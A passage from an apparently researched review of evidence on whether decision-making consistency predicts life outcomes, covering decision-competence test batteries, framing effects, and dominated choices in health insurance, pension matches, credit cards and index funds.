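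The original data and code are public in *Replication data for: Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014). Other researchers can use them to check the calculations and try different adjustments, but they would need data on other households to test whether the result holds beyond these 517.

A new study would need to be larger than the first. Even if the true coefficient is 1.35, a second sample of 517 similar households would have only about a two-in-three chance of producing a significant result. An 80% chance would take about 710 households, or about 2,850 if the true link is half as strong. One small study that found no significant link would be weak evidence against Choi and colleagues' finding. A panel study that tested people when they were young and followed their wealth for 20 years would be far more useful, because it could also show whether the consistency came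 first.

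## Decision-making competence, framing and life outcomes

Psychologists have looked for the effects of bad decisions on evictions, arrests, divorces and illnesses as well as on wealth. Much of this work uses a battery of tests from *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2007), which adapted a test that Parker and Fischhoff had given to teenagers. People with high scores report fewer bad outcomes, but less than half of the battery measures consistency.

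### The seven tasks

Three of the seven tasks, including *resistance to framing*, compare a person's answers with each other. In a sample item from UBC Sauder's *Adult - Decision Making Competence*, a pesticide threatens 1,200 endangered animals. Option A saves 600 for sure, while option B has a 75% chance of saving 800 and a 25% chance of saving none. Participants rate their preference from 1 (definitely A) to 6 (definitely B). Later they rate the same options described as losses. Under A, 600 animals die for sure, and under B, there is a 75% chance that 400 die and a 25% chance that all 1,200 die. Someone who cares only about the outcomes should give the same rating both times.

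Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* that half of the 14 pairs are risky choices like this one. The other half describe one thing in two ways, such as beef that is 80% lean or 20% fat. If $g_i$ and $l_i$ are a person's ratings of the two versions of pair $i$, her score is

$$5 - \frac{1}{14}\sum_{i=1}^{14} |g_i - l_i|,$$

according to the scoring rule in *Opposing associations between sedentary time and decision-making competence in young adults*. She scores 5 if she never changes a rating, and 2 if she answers 2 to one version and 5 to the other every time.

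*Consistency in risk perception* tests whether people's probability judgments are consistent with each other. For example, the chance of having a car accident next year and the chance of driving without one should add up to 100%. The score is the percentage of these checks a person passes. It doesn't measure accuracy, so a careful driver who gives herself a 90% chance of crashing and a 10% chance of not crashing still passes this check.

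*Path independence* tests whether people choose the same way when a gamble has one stage or two. Parker and colleagues report that this task lacked reliability and validity, and later versions of the battery leave it out. Dropping a noisy task is reasonable, but this one was the closest of the seven to a formal axiom of choice. If researchers drop consistency tests that don't correlate with anything, the remaining battery will make consistency look more important than it is.

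The other four tasks compare each answer with an outside standard. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2020) give examples of two of them in *Decision-Making Competence*. In a *sunk cost* item, someone has paid $100 toward a $200 ring when a shop across the street offers the same ring for $90. She can't get the $100 back, but switching would still save her $10. Participants rate how likely they would be to switch, and their score is their average rating over ten such items.

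In *applying decision rules*, participants follow somebody else's instructions. For example, Lisa wants the DVD player with the highest average rating for picture, sound, programming and reliability. One player has ratings of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and another has 4, 4, 2 and 4. The second is correct because it averages 3.5 and the first averages 3.25. The score is the percentage of correct answers, so someone whose own preferences are circular can still get full marks.

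In the *under/overconfidence* task, people answer true-or-false questions and say how sure they are. Their score is one minus the gap between their average confidence and the share they got right, so someone who is 80% sure on average but right 65% of the time scores 0.85. In the *recognizing social norms* task, they estimate how many people their age would say, for example, that it is sometimes OK to steal. Researchers compare these estimates with what participants said about their own views.

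The overall score is a simple average of the standardised task scores. Without the path independence task, only two of the six tasks test consistency, so a low score could come entirely from poor knowledge or difficulty with tables.

### What counts as a bad outcome

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues compared these scores with the *Decision Outcomes Inventory*, a list of 41 bad outcomes that might result from poor decisions, ranging from bankruptcy to blisters from sunburn. Participants say which ones happened to them in the last ten years. According to UBC Sauder's *Decision Outcome Inventory (DOI)*, for most items they first say whether the outcome was possible. For example, they say whether they have rented a film before saying whether they returned one unwatched.

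The simplest score is the percentage of possible outcomes that happened. If 30 were possible for someone and 9 happened, the score is 30%. A second version gives rarer outcomes more weight, on the assumption that they are worse. The two versions correlated at 0.92 in the data that Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2015) analysed in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, so the choice between them matters little.

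The outcomes may not all reflect bad decisions. Parker and colleagues point out that a divorce may be the best way out of a bad marriage, or may be the other person's decision. The list also doesn't rank outcomes by severity, so the simple score treats a foreclosure and a forgotten birthday as equally bad.

### The Pittsburgh study

The 2007 study recruited 360 people aged 18 to 88 through social-service and other community organisations in Pittsburgh. The overall competence score was quite reliable (0.83). Its correlation with avoiding bad outcomes was 0.29, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in them.

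Bruine de Bruin and colleagues say in their 2020 review that the link between competence and avoiding bad outcomes remained after they adjusted for intelligence, reading comprehension, socioeconomic status and demographics. Intelligence alone can't explain much of the link in these data, because competence correlated with an intelligence test at 0.61 but avoiding bad outcomes correlated with it at only 0.13. Adjusting for the test would lower the correlation between competence and outcomes only from 0.29 to about 0.27.

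Socioeconomic status is a more serious alternative explanation. In the 2015 analysis, each additional standard deviation of competence was associated with 0.26 standard deviations fewer bad outcomes before adjustment, and 0.15 after adjustment for age and socioeconomic status. Nearly all of that reduction came from adjusting for socioeconomic status. The remaining association accounts for less than 2% of the variation in outcomes. The researchers inferred people's status from the organisation that had recruited them, a crude measure, so even the smaller figure may include some effects of poverty.

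The 2015 analysis also looked at each outcome separately. The table compares people in the bottom and top halves of the competence scores. An odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less likely for people with higher scores. For example, a ratio of 0.25 means the odds were three-quarters lower for each standard deviation increase in competence.

| Outcome | Bottom half | Top half | Odds ratio | Adjusted for age and status |
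|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed from a rented home early | 23.6% | 3.4% | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Quit a job after a week | 23.2% | 2.6% | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Mortgage or loan foreclosed | 12.9% | 2.9% | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Utilities cut off for late payment | 27.9% | 4.6% | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Diagnosed with type 2 diabetes | 9.5% | 4.7% | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Declared bankruptcy | 12.2% | 5.9% | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Paid rent or mortgage two weeks late | 31.6% | 19.4% | 0.70 | 0.99 |
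| Over $5,000 in credit card debt | 30.1% | 43.6% | 1.43 | 1.49 |

Before adjustment, more competent people had significantly lower odds of 23 of the 41 outcomes. After adjustment, the number fell to 12, still far more than the one or so expected by chance. The link with late rent disappeared and the link with bankruptcy nearly did, which suggests that these outcomes depend more on how much money people have than on how they decide. More competent people were more likely to have large credit card debts, perhaps because banks offer them higher limits.

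### Could careless answers explain the link?

The same people completed the competence battery and reported their life outcomes, both in group sessions. Parker and colleagues argue that this shouldn't create a false link between the two, because the battery measures performance and only the outcomes are self-reported. Someone unusually willing to admit failures will report more bad outcomes, but that willingness won't make them do worse on the battery.

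Someone who ticks boxes at random will contradict himself on the framing pairs and also report rare misfortunes, so careless answering can create a link between the two. Only 1.2% of the top half reported more than five speeding tickets. If the true rate were the same in the bottom half but one in ten people there answered at random, about 6% of the bottom half would report it. The actual figure was 8.1%, so carelessness could produce most of a gap this size.

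Random answering can't easily produce the largest gaps. It would explain the gap in removals from rented homes only if more than 40% of the bottom half had answered at random. Some of the link is therefore probably real, although people may have forgotten or hidden some bad outcomes. Parker and colleagues were surprised by how many bad outcomes people reported, and they recommend checking some of them against independent data.

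### The same people at 19 and 30

The 2018 follow-up used a long-running American study of children of fathers with and without a history of substance-use disorders. Of its participants, 146 took the youth version of the battery at about age 19 and the adult version at about 30. Their overall scores correlated at 0.50, or 0.33 after adjusting for cognitive ability, which is impressive for short paper tests taken 11 years apart.

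The separate tasks were much less stable. The reliabilities below come from the Pittsburgh sample and measure how closely the items within each task correlate with each other (Cronbach's alpha).

| Task | What the answers have to match | Reliability | Correlation, ages 19 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to framing | Each other | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Consistency in risk perception | Each other | 0.72 | 0.07 |
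| Resistance to sunk costs | A rule about past spending | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Applying decision rules | The correct option | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Under/overconfidence | The share of correct answers | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| Recognizing social norms | Other people's opinions | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Overall score | | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Scores on the task about following instructions are the most stable, and scores on the two consistency tasks are among the least. Their low stability partly reflects poor measurement at age 19. The youth version had only five framing pairs, with a reliability of about 0.2, so even a perfectly stable trait would have produced a correlation of only about 0.4. Correcting for this suggests that resistance to framing is moderately stable, but it barely raises the estimate for consistency in risk perception.

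People who scored higher on decision-making competence at 19 had been less delinquent as teenagers (r = −0.33). Their mothers had reported the delinquency, so self-report can't explain the correlation. Adjusting for cognitive ability reduced it to −0.14. For the adult test, the same adjustment left most of the correlations with risky behaviour statistically insignificant.

The order of events also means these results can't show that poor decision-making causes trouble. Mothers reported on delinquency when participants were about 14, and most of the other behaviour dates from 16 or earlier, years before anyone took the battery. Growing up in a troubled home could have led to both delinquency and a low score. The only behaviour measured after participants first took the battery was drinking and cannabis use at about 22. Those who scored higher at 19 used slightly less cannabis (a correlation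 of −0.15) but drank slightly more (0.10), and neither link was significant after adjustment for cognitive ability.

### Swedish police and social workers

A Swedish project did not replicate the Pittsburgh result. In *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making* (2015), 111 social workers completed five of the competence tasks and an inventory of bad outcomes that omitted the original questions on sex, drunk driving and jail. No single task correlated significantly with the outcomes. Together the tasks explained an extra 5% of the variation in outcomes, about what five sets of random numbers would explain in a sample of this size. The tasks also did not predict daily hassles or life satisfaction, either among the social workers or among 90 police investigators.

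The sample was too small to rule out a modest link. With 110 people, a study would detect a correlation of 0.29 nearly nine times out of ten, but one of 0.15 only about a third of the time. Only 15% of the invited social workers completed the survey, and they may have been unusually careful.

The study suggests that decision skills may matter less within high-performing groups. The results also fit an explanation less favorable to the battery, that the Pittsburgh link came largely from comparing rich people with poor ones. Social workers in one country have similar jobs and incomes, so a link due to socioeconomic status should shrink among them.

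Procrastination and emotional intelligence predicted the social workers' outcomes much better, with correlations of −0.40 and 0.32. But the social workers reported their own procrastination and emotional skills, as well as their own outcomes. Someone who wants to look good tends to give favorable answers about both, so these correlations may be inflated in a way that the competence results aren't.

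### Framing on its own

Among the battery's tasks, resistance to framing is the clearest test of whether people choose inconsistently, but it is only moderately reliable. Its reliability was 0.62 in Pittsburgh, 0.70 in the 11-year follow-up and about 0.55 in the two Swedish samples. *Accounting for Individual Differences in Decision-Making Competence*, which used an Italian version, reports a reliability of 0.67.

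The score also doesn't distinguish a framing effect from random error, because it counts a change of rating in either direction. A man whose ratings move up or down one point at random scores 4. A woman who always moves one point toward the gamble when she reads about losses also scores 4, although only she is predictably open to manipulation. Someone who answers entirely at random would average about 3.1, and someone who rates every question 3 gets a perfect 5. Averaging the signed differences would let random changes cancel out and leave the effect of the wording.

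Some sensitivity to wording may be sensible. Parker and colleagues cite work by Sher and McKenzie on what people infer from descriptions. Speakers usually give a success rate for a team they think is doing well and a failure rate for one they think is doing badly, so a listener can reasonably treat the choice of words as information. This applies less well to a test in which the same person reads both versions, but people may still respond to the wording out of habit.

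The most direct evidence on whether framing predicts bad outcomes by itself comes from the Swedish social workers, among whom the correlation was 0.035 (95% confidence interval about −0.15 to 0.22). Both measures were so noisy that a true correlation of 0.20 would have appeared as about 0.13, which a study of this size would fail to detect roughly three times out of four. Social workers who resisted framing were somewhat more satisfied with their lives (0.23), but the same correlation among the police investigators was −0.05. There is therefore little reason to think that susceptibility to framing helps predict how someone's life will go, though a modest link remains possible.

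### Counting many biases

The economists Stango, Yoong and Zinman (2018), in *Quicksand or Bedrock*, measured a broader range of behavioural biases in a larger, representative sample of Americans. Individually, the biases were associated with worse financial outcomes even after extensive adjustment, and adjusting for people's other biases did not change this. Correcting for low effort in the survey made the links slightly stronger. If careless answers had created the links, the correction should have weakened them, so this is evidence against the problem that might affect the Pittsburgh data.

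Stango and Zinman also counted how many of 17 potential biases each person showed, measuring them in two rounds nearly three years apart. People with more biases were in worse financial condition. In an earlier version of this work, Stango, Yoong and Zinman report a strong link even after adjusting for demographics, risk attitudes, patience and cognitive ability. Stango and Zinman later extended the comparison to well-being and health in *We Are All Behavioural, More, or Less* (2023).

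The biases also seem to last. When Stango and Zinman retested people after three years, each person's ranking on a given bias correlated moderately with their earlier ranking, and far more strongly after correction for measurement error.

This study gives better evidence than the Pittsburgh study that poor scores on decision tasks go with financial trouble, because its sample represents the country and its statistical adjustments are more extensive. It is less clear that inconsistency causes the trouble. A bias here means a departure from a standard economic model, and some departures, such as a steady dislike of unknown odds, can be consistent. A simple count also gives every bias the same weight, although some must do far more harm than others.

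Batteries from the heuristics-and-biases tradition have a similar problem. *Real-World Correlates of Performance on Heuristics and Biases Tasks* (Toplak and colleagues, 2017) compared adults' thinking styles and performance on five tasks with their answers to a questionnaire about their lives. One task tests for *ratio bias*, which leads people to make the dominated choice of eight winning tickets in 100 over one in ten because eight sounds like more. But other tasks test whether people can judge the logic of an argument, reason about statistics or resist a tempting wrong answer. A link between scores on such a battery and people's lives might therefore come from reasoning ability, even if inconsistent choices did no harm.

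### Decisions and health in old age

The Pittsburgh data provide only weak evidence of a link between competence and health. People who scored in the bottom half on competence were twice as likely to have type 2 diabetes, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis adjusted for age and socioeconomic status.

*Temporal Discounting Is Associated with an Increased Risk of Mortality* followed more than 400 older people without dementia and measured their discount rates, or how strongly they preferred money now to more money later. A person with the highest discount rate was about twice as likely to die during the study as a person with the lowest. The link remained after adjusting for initial cognitive function and vascular disease.

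The doubled risk comes from comparing the two extremes, so the difference between typical people is much smaller. Impatience is also different from inconsistency, since someone who always takes $50 today over $80 next year can have a stable ranking. She may also have a good reason for her choice. If she feels her health failing, she is less likely to live to spend the $80, so poor health could cause the impatience.

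Mental decline could also affect both decisions and survival. Boyle, Yu and colleagues (2012) argue in *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons* that decline can impair decisions even in people without Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. The review *Measures of decision-making ability and functional outcomes in older adults* lists growing inconsistency among the possible changes in old age and describes such changes as particularly pronounced in people with cognitive impairment.

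If that is right, adjusting for cognitive function at the start of a study isn't enough. Suppose two men have the same memory score today, but one has had it all his life and the other has fallen to it from a much higher level over five years. The second man may be making worse decisions and may also be closer to death, because the same illness is causing both. Researchers who measure cognition only once will treat the two men as equal and may attribute the difference in survival to their decisions. They would need several years of cognitive tests from before the decision test to adjust for how fast each person was declining.

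## Pricing dominated choices in insurance, pensions, credit and investment

A dominated choice has a clear price, unlike a low consistency score, because the terms of both the chosen option and the better one are known. Economists have found many such choices in the records of employers and banks, and some cost people several percent of their pay every year. It is harder to tell whether these people had incoherent preferences or just didn't understand what they were buying.

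### How to show that a choice is dominated

Suppose an American employer offers two health plans that cover the same treatments at the same hospitals. An employee pays a *premium* for the year's cover. She also pays her own medical bills up to an amount called the *deductible*, and the plan pays the rest. Plan A has a premium of $1,000 and a deductible of $1,000. Plan B's premium is $600 higher and its deductible is $500 lower.

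| Medical bills for the year | Total cost of plan A | Total cost of plan B | Loss from choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000 | $1,600 | $600 |
| $750 | $1,750 | $2,100 | $350 |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $2,100 | $100 |
| $20,000 | $2,000 | $2,100 | $100 |

Plan B leaves her $100 to $600 worse off whatever happens. Neither poor health nor a dislike of risk is a reason to choose it, because she pays more under plan B even in her worst year.

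Taxes can change whether plan B is dominated. American employees usually pay premiums out of untaxed wages, so if her tax rate is $t$, plan B's extra premium costs her only $600(1-t)$ dollars. At a rate of 25% that is $450, and plan B would save her $50 in a year with high bills. Plan B remains dominated only if her tax rate is one-sixth or less, or if she can also pay her medical bills from untaxed money.

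The more expensive plan might also give access to better doctors. Liu and Sydnor (2020), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, compared plans across American firms but did not know which doctors each plan covered, so they assumed, as earlier studies suggested, that the high-deductible plan's network was at least as good. Leive, Friedberg and Davis (2024), in *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance*, avoided most of this problem by studying a public university where all three plans had the same network. The plans still had different deductibles for care outside the network, so the researchers left out employees who had spent more than $500 on such care.

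An employee without savings may struggle to pay a $1,000 bill in January. Under plan A she pays $500 more of it than under plan B, but her premiums are $50 a month lower. If she borrows the $500 and uses the $50 a month to repay it, plan A is still cheaper unless the lender charges more than about 2.9% a month. Most credit cards charge less than that, but payday lenders charge far more.

Changing plans also takes time. An afternoon of paperwork might explain why someone stays in a plan that costs her an extra $100, but not why she stays for years in one that costs her an extra $1,700 a year. Paperwork also can't explain why new employees choose dominated plans, since they have to pick a plan anyway.

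Real plans rarely differ as neatly as A and B. In 2015 the university's most generous plan cost an employee and spouse $2,904 in premiums and had a $500 deductible. Its low-coverage plan cost $360 and had a $4,000 deductible, but the university also paid $1,500 into the employee's own *health savings account*. A couple with no medical bills would spend $2,904 on the generous plan and come out $1,140 ahead on the low-coverage one. With bills of $4,000, they would pay $3,754 under the generous plan and $2,860 under the other. But above the deductible, the generous plan pays 90% of bills and the low-coverage plan pays 80%, so before tax the generous plan becomes cheaper once the couple's bills pass about $13,000. For very high bills the low-coverage plan is cheaper again, because each plan has a yearly limit on what members pay.

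For cases like this, Leive and colleagues use *second-order stochastic dominance*. Let $F_1(y)$ and $F_2(y)$ be the chances that plan 1 and plan 2 leave someone with $y$ or less at the end of the year. Plan 1 dominates plan 2 in this sense if, for every $x$,

$$\int_{-\infty}^{x} F_1(y)\,dy \leq \int_{-\infty}^{x} F_2(y)\,dy.$$

Anyone who likes money and dislikes risk will then prefer plan 1. This test depends on the odds of different medical bills, which Leive and colleagues estimated from the claims of employees of similar age, sex and past spending. This is a weakness because an employee who knows that her husband needs a $30,000 operation can sensibly choose the generous plan, and the test may still count her choice as dominated.

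### A firm where employees built their own plans

*Choose to Lose* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2017), the cleanest study of dominated insurance, examined the choices of 23,894 employees at a large American firm. Each employee built a plan by choosing among four deductibles, two rates of cover above the deductible, three yearly limits and two fees for visiting a doctor, giving 48 possible plans. The plans differed only in these financial terms, so nobody could have chosen a more expensive plan to get different doctors.

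The firm priced its plans so that nearly every plan with a low deductible cost more than an otherwise identical plan with a $1,000 deductible, whatever the employee's medical bills. In one example from *Health Insurance and the Affliction of Choice* (Bhargava 2015), employees paid an extra $630 in premiums to lower the deductible from $1,000 to $500. This saved them an average of $230 in medical costs, so before tax they lost $400 on average and at least $130.

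After allowing for tax, 55% of employees chose a dominated plan, and their excess spending equalled 24% of their premiums. Low-paid employees were significantly more likely to choose dominated plans, and most employees didn't switch to a better plan the following year.

Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor then ran experiments in which about 4,000 American adults made hypothetical choices. The researchers first cut the menu to four plans that differed only in price and deductible. Most people still chose a dominated plan, so the number of options can't have been the main problem. Most participants also understood health insurance too poorly to work out which plan was better value, so informed dislike of high deductibles wasn't the main reason either.

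Bhargava suggests that people chose plans to match how they saw themselves, taking a low deductible if they thought they were sickly or cautious and a high one if they felt healthy or bold, without comparing what the plans cost. This rule is sensible when insurers price plans so that each suits somebody, but at this firm it cost the people who thought they were sickly several hundred dollars a year.

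Participants in the experiments had no money at stake, so they may have thought less carefully than they would about their own insurance. But most of the employees made the same mistake with their own money.

### Why so many menus contain bad plans

Liu and Sydnor used a national survey of employers to check whether it is rare for almost all of a firm's plans to be dominated low-deductible ones. They looked at firms that offered a high-deductible plan and exactly one plan with a lower deductible. Between 2011 and 2016, the high-deductible plan had the lower worst-case cost at 62% of these firms. It typically saved employees about $600 in premiums and came with about $500 from the employer, while its yearly limit on out-of-pocket costs was only $600 to $800 higher.

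In the 2015 data, Liu and Sydnor estimated that the high-deductible plan was cheaper at every level of medical bills at a third of firms, and that it had second-order stochastic dominance over the low-deductible plan at about half. Across all firms offering both plans, choosing the high deductible would save an employee an average of more than $500 a year. Most employees chose the lower deductible, even at firms where the high-deductible plan was dominant. The exact shares are uncertain because the estimates rest on simplified versions of each plan and on the assumption about doctors, but menus that include a dominated plan are clearly common.

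One reason low-deductible plans can be dominated is that healthy people tend to choose high deductibles. Suppose the extra cover in a low-deductible plan is worth $500 a year, and its members' bills are another $800 higher because they are sicker. If the employer contributes the same amount to every plan, members pay the whole $1,300 difference in premiums. Liu and Sydnor found that premium gaps were larger than the difference in cover could explain, and that employers on average contributed about equally to both plans. Some employers contributed more to high-deductible plans. If they had contributed equally, a little under half of the cases of strict dominance would have disappeared.

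A health plan that was a reasonable choice at first can also become dominated later. In *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (2013), Handel studied a large firm that required its employees to choose from a new menu of plans one year, then kept them in the same plan unless they asked to switch. When prices changed, one plan became dominated for some employees, but many of them stayed in it. In his model, the average employee behaved as if switching would cost about $2,000.

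Inertia explains much less elsewhere. More than 90% of new employees at the university Leive and colleagues studied chose a dominated plan, although they had no earlier choice to carry over. Brooks and Hamman (2018) likewise found that employees who had to choose actively did no better than those who could let last year's choice carry over.

Dutch residents can accept a higher health insurance deductible in return for a lower premium. Neither option dominates, because the better choice depends on a person's health. *The Socioeconomic Distribution of Choice Quality* (Handel, Kolstad and colleagues, 2024) therefore assessed people's choices using population records of both their medical care and their insurance. People with higher incomes, more education or training in a quantitative field chose better. Household income was almost three times higher among the best 5% of choosers than among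 those at the bottom.

In an earlier version, *The Social Determinants of Choice Quality* (2020), Handel and colleagues also found that people made better choices when their co-workers, neighbours and relatives did. This suggests that part of the gap between rich and poor comes from whom people can ask for advice. However, they estimated that offering the high deductible brought little benefit, especially to people on low incomes, who were in worse health and so had less to gain from it.

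### Missing out on pension contributions

Many American employers add money to an employee's pension account when she contributes. If the employer matches contributions at 50%, an employee who puts in $1,000 immediately has $1,500 in the account. Turning down the match isn't always a mistake, because she may need the money soon and would normally pay a tax penalty for taking it out early.

Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2011), in *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk*, avoided this problem by studying employees over 59½, who could withdraw money without a penalty and whose employers could no longer take back their matching contributions. A 60-year-old in this group can contribute $1,000, collect the $500 match and withdraw everything, so contributing leaves her better off whatever she wants the money for.

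Choi, Laibson and Madrian studied seven firms. At the average firm, 36% of eligible employees over 59½ contributed too little to get the full employer match. These employees gave up an average of $507 a year, or 1.6% of their pay. The researchers also sent some employees a survey that explained how much matching money they were missing. Those who completed it raised their contributions by only 0.67% of income, a change small enough to be due to chance. Ignorance of the match therefore can't fully explain the low contributions, unless employees also ignored or disbelieved what the survey told them.

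### Do the same people make both mistakes?

If a general weakness in decision-making causes dominated choices, people who choose bad health plans should also miss out on pension money. Leive and colleagues had records of both decisions for 16,096 university employees between 2014 and 2017. The university matched half of what employees put into a voluntary pension account, up to a limit.

| | Received the pension match | Missed the pension match |
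|---|---|---|
| Chose a dominated health plan | 59.6% | Just over a third |
| Avoided a dominated health plan | Under 5% | 1.8% |

Leive and colleagues found that about 36% of employees in a dominated health plan missed their employer's retirement match, compared with 28% of those who avoided one. Adjusting for age, salary, sex, job and household size barely changed the gap. Among employees between 59½ and 65, for whom missing the match is hardest to justify, the gap was larger, with 33% missing it compared with 18%. The link remained when the researchers excluded employees whose medical spending fell in the range where the generous plan is cheaper.

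The gap amounts to a correlation of only about 0.04, because almost everyone had chosen a dominated plan. By 2023 about half the employees avoided dominated plans, and the figures from a survey that year imply a correlation of about 0.09. Someone's choice of health plan therefore does very little to predict whether she misses the pension match.

In *Are People Systematically Inactive Across Financial Decisions?*, Andersen, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found no such link in Danish records. People who failed to refinance their mortgage when interest rates made it worthwhile were not systematically the ones who failed to respond to changes in pension incentives. But Jørring, cited by Leive and colleagues, found that bank customers who paid late fees were more likely to mismanage card debt or miss a good time to refinance.

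These results are compatible if people have only a weak general tendency to make financial mistakes and err mostly for reasons specific to each decision. American employees learn about their health plans and pensions from the same personnel office, so those who don't understand one may well not understand the other, whereas Danish homeowners learn about mortgages and pensions from different places. Either way, general inconsistency could explain only a small part of who makes which mistake.

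More than 60% of university employees earning under $40,000 both chose a dominated health plan and missed the pension match, compared with 9% of those earning over $120,000. Impatience for cash might explain why poorer people skip pension contributions, but it should also have made them choose the health plan with the lowest premium. Only the 1.8% who missed the match but avoided a dominated health plan fit that explanation.

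A shortage of cash for medical bills better explains some of the others. Employees who doubted that they could find $2,000 in an emergency were more than twice as likely to make both mistakes. Adjusting for their knowledge of their benefits and of finance in general halved this difference. Leive and colleagues also simulated employees who had to borrow at high interest to pay medical bills, and estimated that this could account for 5% to 10% of the dominated health plan choices.

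### Expensive credit and expensive funds

Credit cards offer a good test because a pound of interest on one card is as bad as a pound on another. Suppose a man owes £2,000 on a card that charges 15% and £1,000 on a card that charges 25%, and has £300 left after making the minimum payments. Putting all of it toward the 25% card would save him £75 in interest over the next year. Splitting it in proportion to the balances, with £200 going to the 15% card and £100 to the 25% card, would save him £55.

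Gathergood, Mahoney and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Individuals Repay Their Debt?*, found this pattern in linked data on people with several cards. A *balance-matching heuristic* accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in repayments, and the same people kept following it over time. The share they misallocated didn't fall when the difference in interest rates between cards was larger. If people were ignoring losses because they were too small to be worth their attention, they should have taken more care when the losses grew.

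In *The Age of Reason*, Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues (2009) compared mistakes across ages in ten types of credit transaction. One involved offers to move a debt to a new card at a low introductory rate. New purchases on that card usually carried a much higher rate, and repayments went first toward the cheap transferred debt, so borrowers were better off moving the debt but continuing to shop with the old card. Middle-aged borrowers made fewer mistakes than younger or older ones, and costs were lowest at around age 53. The young may lack experience and the old may have lost some cognitive ability, but the study compared people of different ages at one time, so differences between generations could also contribute.

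Some apparent mistakes with credit are easier to justify. Someone who owes £2,000 on a card at 20% and keeps £2,000 in savings at 2% loses £360 a year by not using her savings to clear the debt. But she may prefer to keep both if she expects that she or her husband would soon run the card up again. In *Does Saving Cause Borrowing?* (2025), researchers encouraged people to save. Those who responded most cut their spending and saved about $206 more a month, but left their card debt unchanged. This fits a model in which people hold savings alongside debt to limit their own or their partners' spending.

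*Intra-household Frictions, Anchoring, and the Credit Card Debt Puzzle* (2025) found that couples held 42% more savings alongside credit card debt, relative to income, when the analysis treated each couple as a unit instead of as two individuals. One partner can have savings while the other has debts, so each may be making sensible choices even though the household loses money. The paper also found that people who regularly paid at or near the minimum on their cards accounted for 59% of the savings that individuals held alongside their own debts, apparently because they anchored on the minimum payment.

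Investment funds provide another simple test. An *index fund* buys all the shares in a published list, so two funds that follow the same list earn nearly the same return before fees. If $10,000 grows at 6% a year for 30 years, a fund with a 0.1% annual fee leaves the investor with about $7,400 more than one with a 0.6% fee.

In *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?* (2010), Choi, Laibson and Madrian asked people to divide $10,000 among four funds that all followed the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and paid them according to how their choices performed. The participants got none of the advice or customer service that might justify a higher fee, yet they overwhelmingly failed to choose the cheapest fund. Many still failed to choose it when the experimenters showed them the fees.

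People choosing among the funds looked most at each fund's average return since it began. This number is useless for choosing among funds that hold the same shares, because it mostly reflects whether the fund started before a good or a bad period. People with more financial knowledge paid lower fees.

### The losses compared

The share of people who err and the size of the loss vary a lot between markets.

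| Choice | Study | Share erring | Loss per year | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low deductible at one firm | Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor | 55% | Not stated here in dollars | 24% of premiums |
| Dominated health plan at a university | Leive and colleagues | 94% | $1,350 median, about $1,700 average | Over 2% of pay for more than half of employees |
| Low deductible across US firms | Liu and Sydnor | Most employees | Over $500 average | Not available |
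| Missed match after age 59½ | Choi, Laibson and Madrian | 36% | $507 average | 1.6% of pay |

Employees' losses at the university are the largest partly because Leive and colleagues use the weaker definition of dominance and use estimated medical bills to calculate each employee's expected loss. The losses are also unusual because the university paid so much into the low-coverage plan's savings account. Employees who made no voluntary pension contributions overpaid for health insurance by about 3.5% of their salary on average, more than many of them would have had to contribute to get the match.

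Leive and colleagues also estimate how much four years of overpaying would reduce wealth at retirement. Employees who chose a dominated plan at least once lost more than $12,700 on average, or over $7,000 in present value. This assumes they would otherwise have put the money into a pension account at 2% real interest and collected any match still available. Someone who would have spent the money overpays by the same amount, but her wealth at retirement is no lower.

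These sums could produce wealth gaps like the one in the Dutch experiment by Choi, Kariv and colleagues. Saving $1,350 a year for 35 years at 2% interest gives about $67,000. In the experiment, a one standard deviation increase in consistency was associated with about €17,000 more wealth at the median. But none of the market studies in the table tested people's consistency, so they can't show that inconsistent people make these mistakes more often.

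A loss to one person is not always a loss to society. The fees on an expensive index fund go to the company that runs it. Healthy people who stay in an overpriced health plan help pay for its sicker members. Handel estimated that if a policy led employees to choose better for themselves, healthy employees would leave the generous plan and its premiums would rise. In his model, this doubled the welfare loss that already resulted from healthy and sick employees choosing different plans.

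### Ignorance, inattention and incoherence

A dominated choice shows incoherent preferences only if the person wanted to save money and understood the options. Suppose plan B costs $600 more than plan A and has a deductible that is $500 lower. An employee wrongly believes that the deductible applies to each hospital visit instead of to the whole year. She expects three visits that cost over $1,000 each, so she chooses plan B because she thinks it will save her $1,500 in deductibles. Her preferences are coherent, but she loses at least $100 because the lower deductible can save her at most $500 a year.

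Many employees did not know facts of this kind. In Leive and colleagues' 2023 survey, only 61.0% knew that money in a health savings account carries over to the next year, and 32.4% knew how much the university paid in. Over 40% of those who missed both of these questions and a third about the pension match had made both mistakes, compared with less than 1% of those who got all three right. Having a health savings account probably explains some of this difference, because anyone who has one soon finds out that the money carries over.

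A randomised part of the survey provides more convincing evidence. Some employees first saw three hypothetical plans in a table of premiums and deductibles, while others first saw a graph of what each plan would cost them at three levels of medical need. The graph reduced the share choosing a dominated plan from 55.2% to 45.7%. Difficulty with the arithmetic therefore causes some of these choices, but nearly half of the employees who saw the graph still chose a dominated plan with the costs already calculated.

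Brooks and Hamman also found that 35% of employees who answered the study's knowledge questions correctly had still enrolled in a dominated plan.

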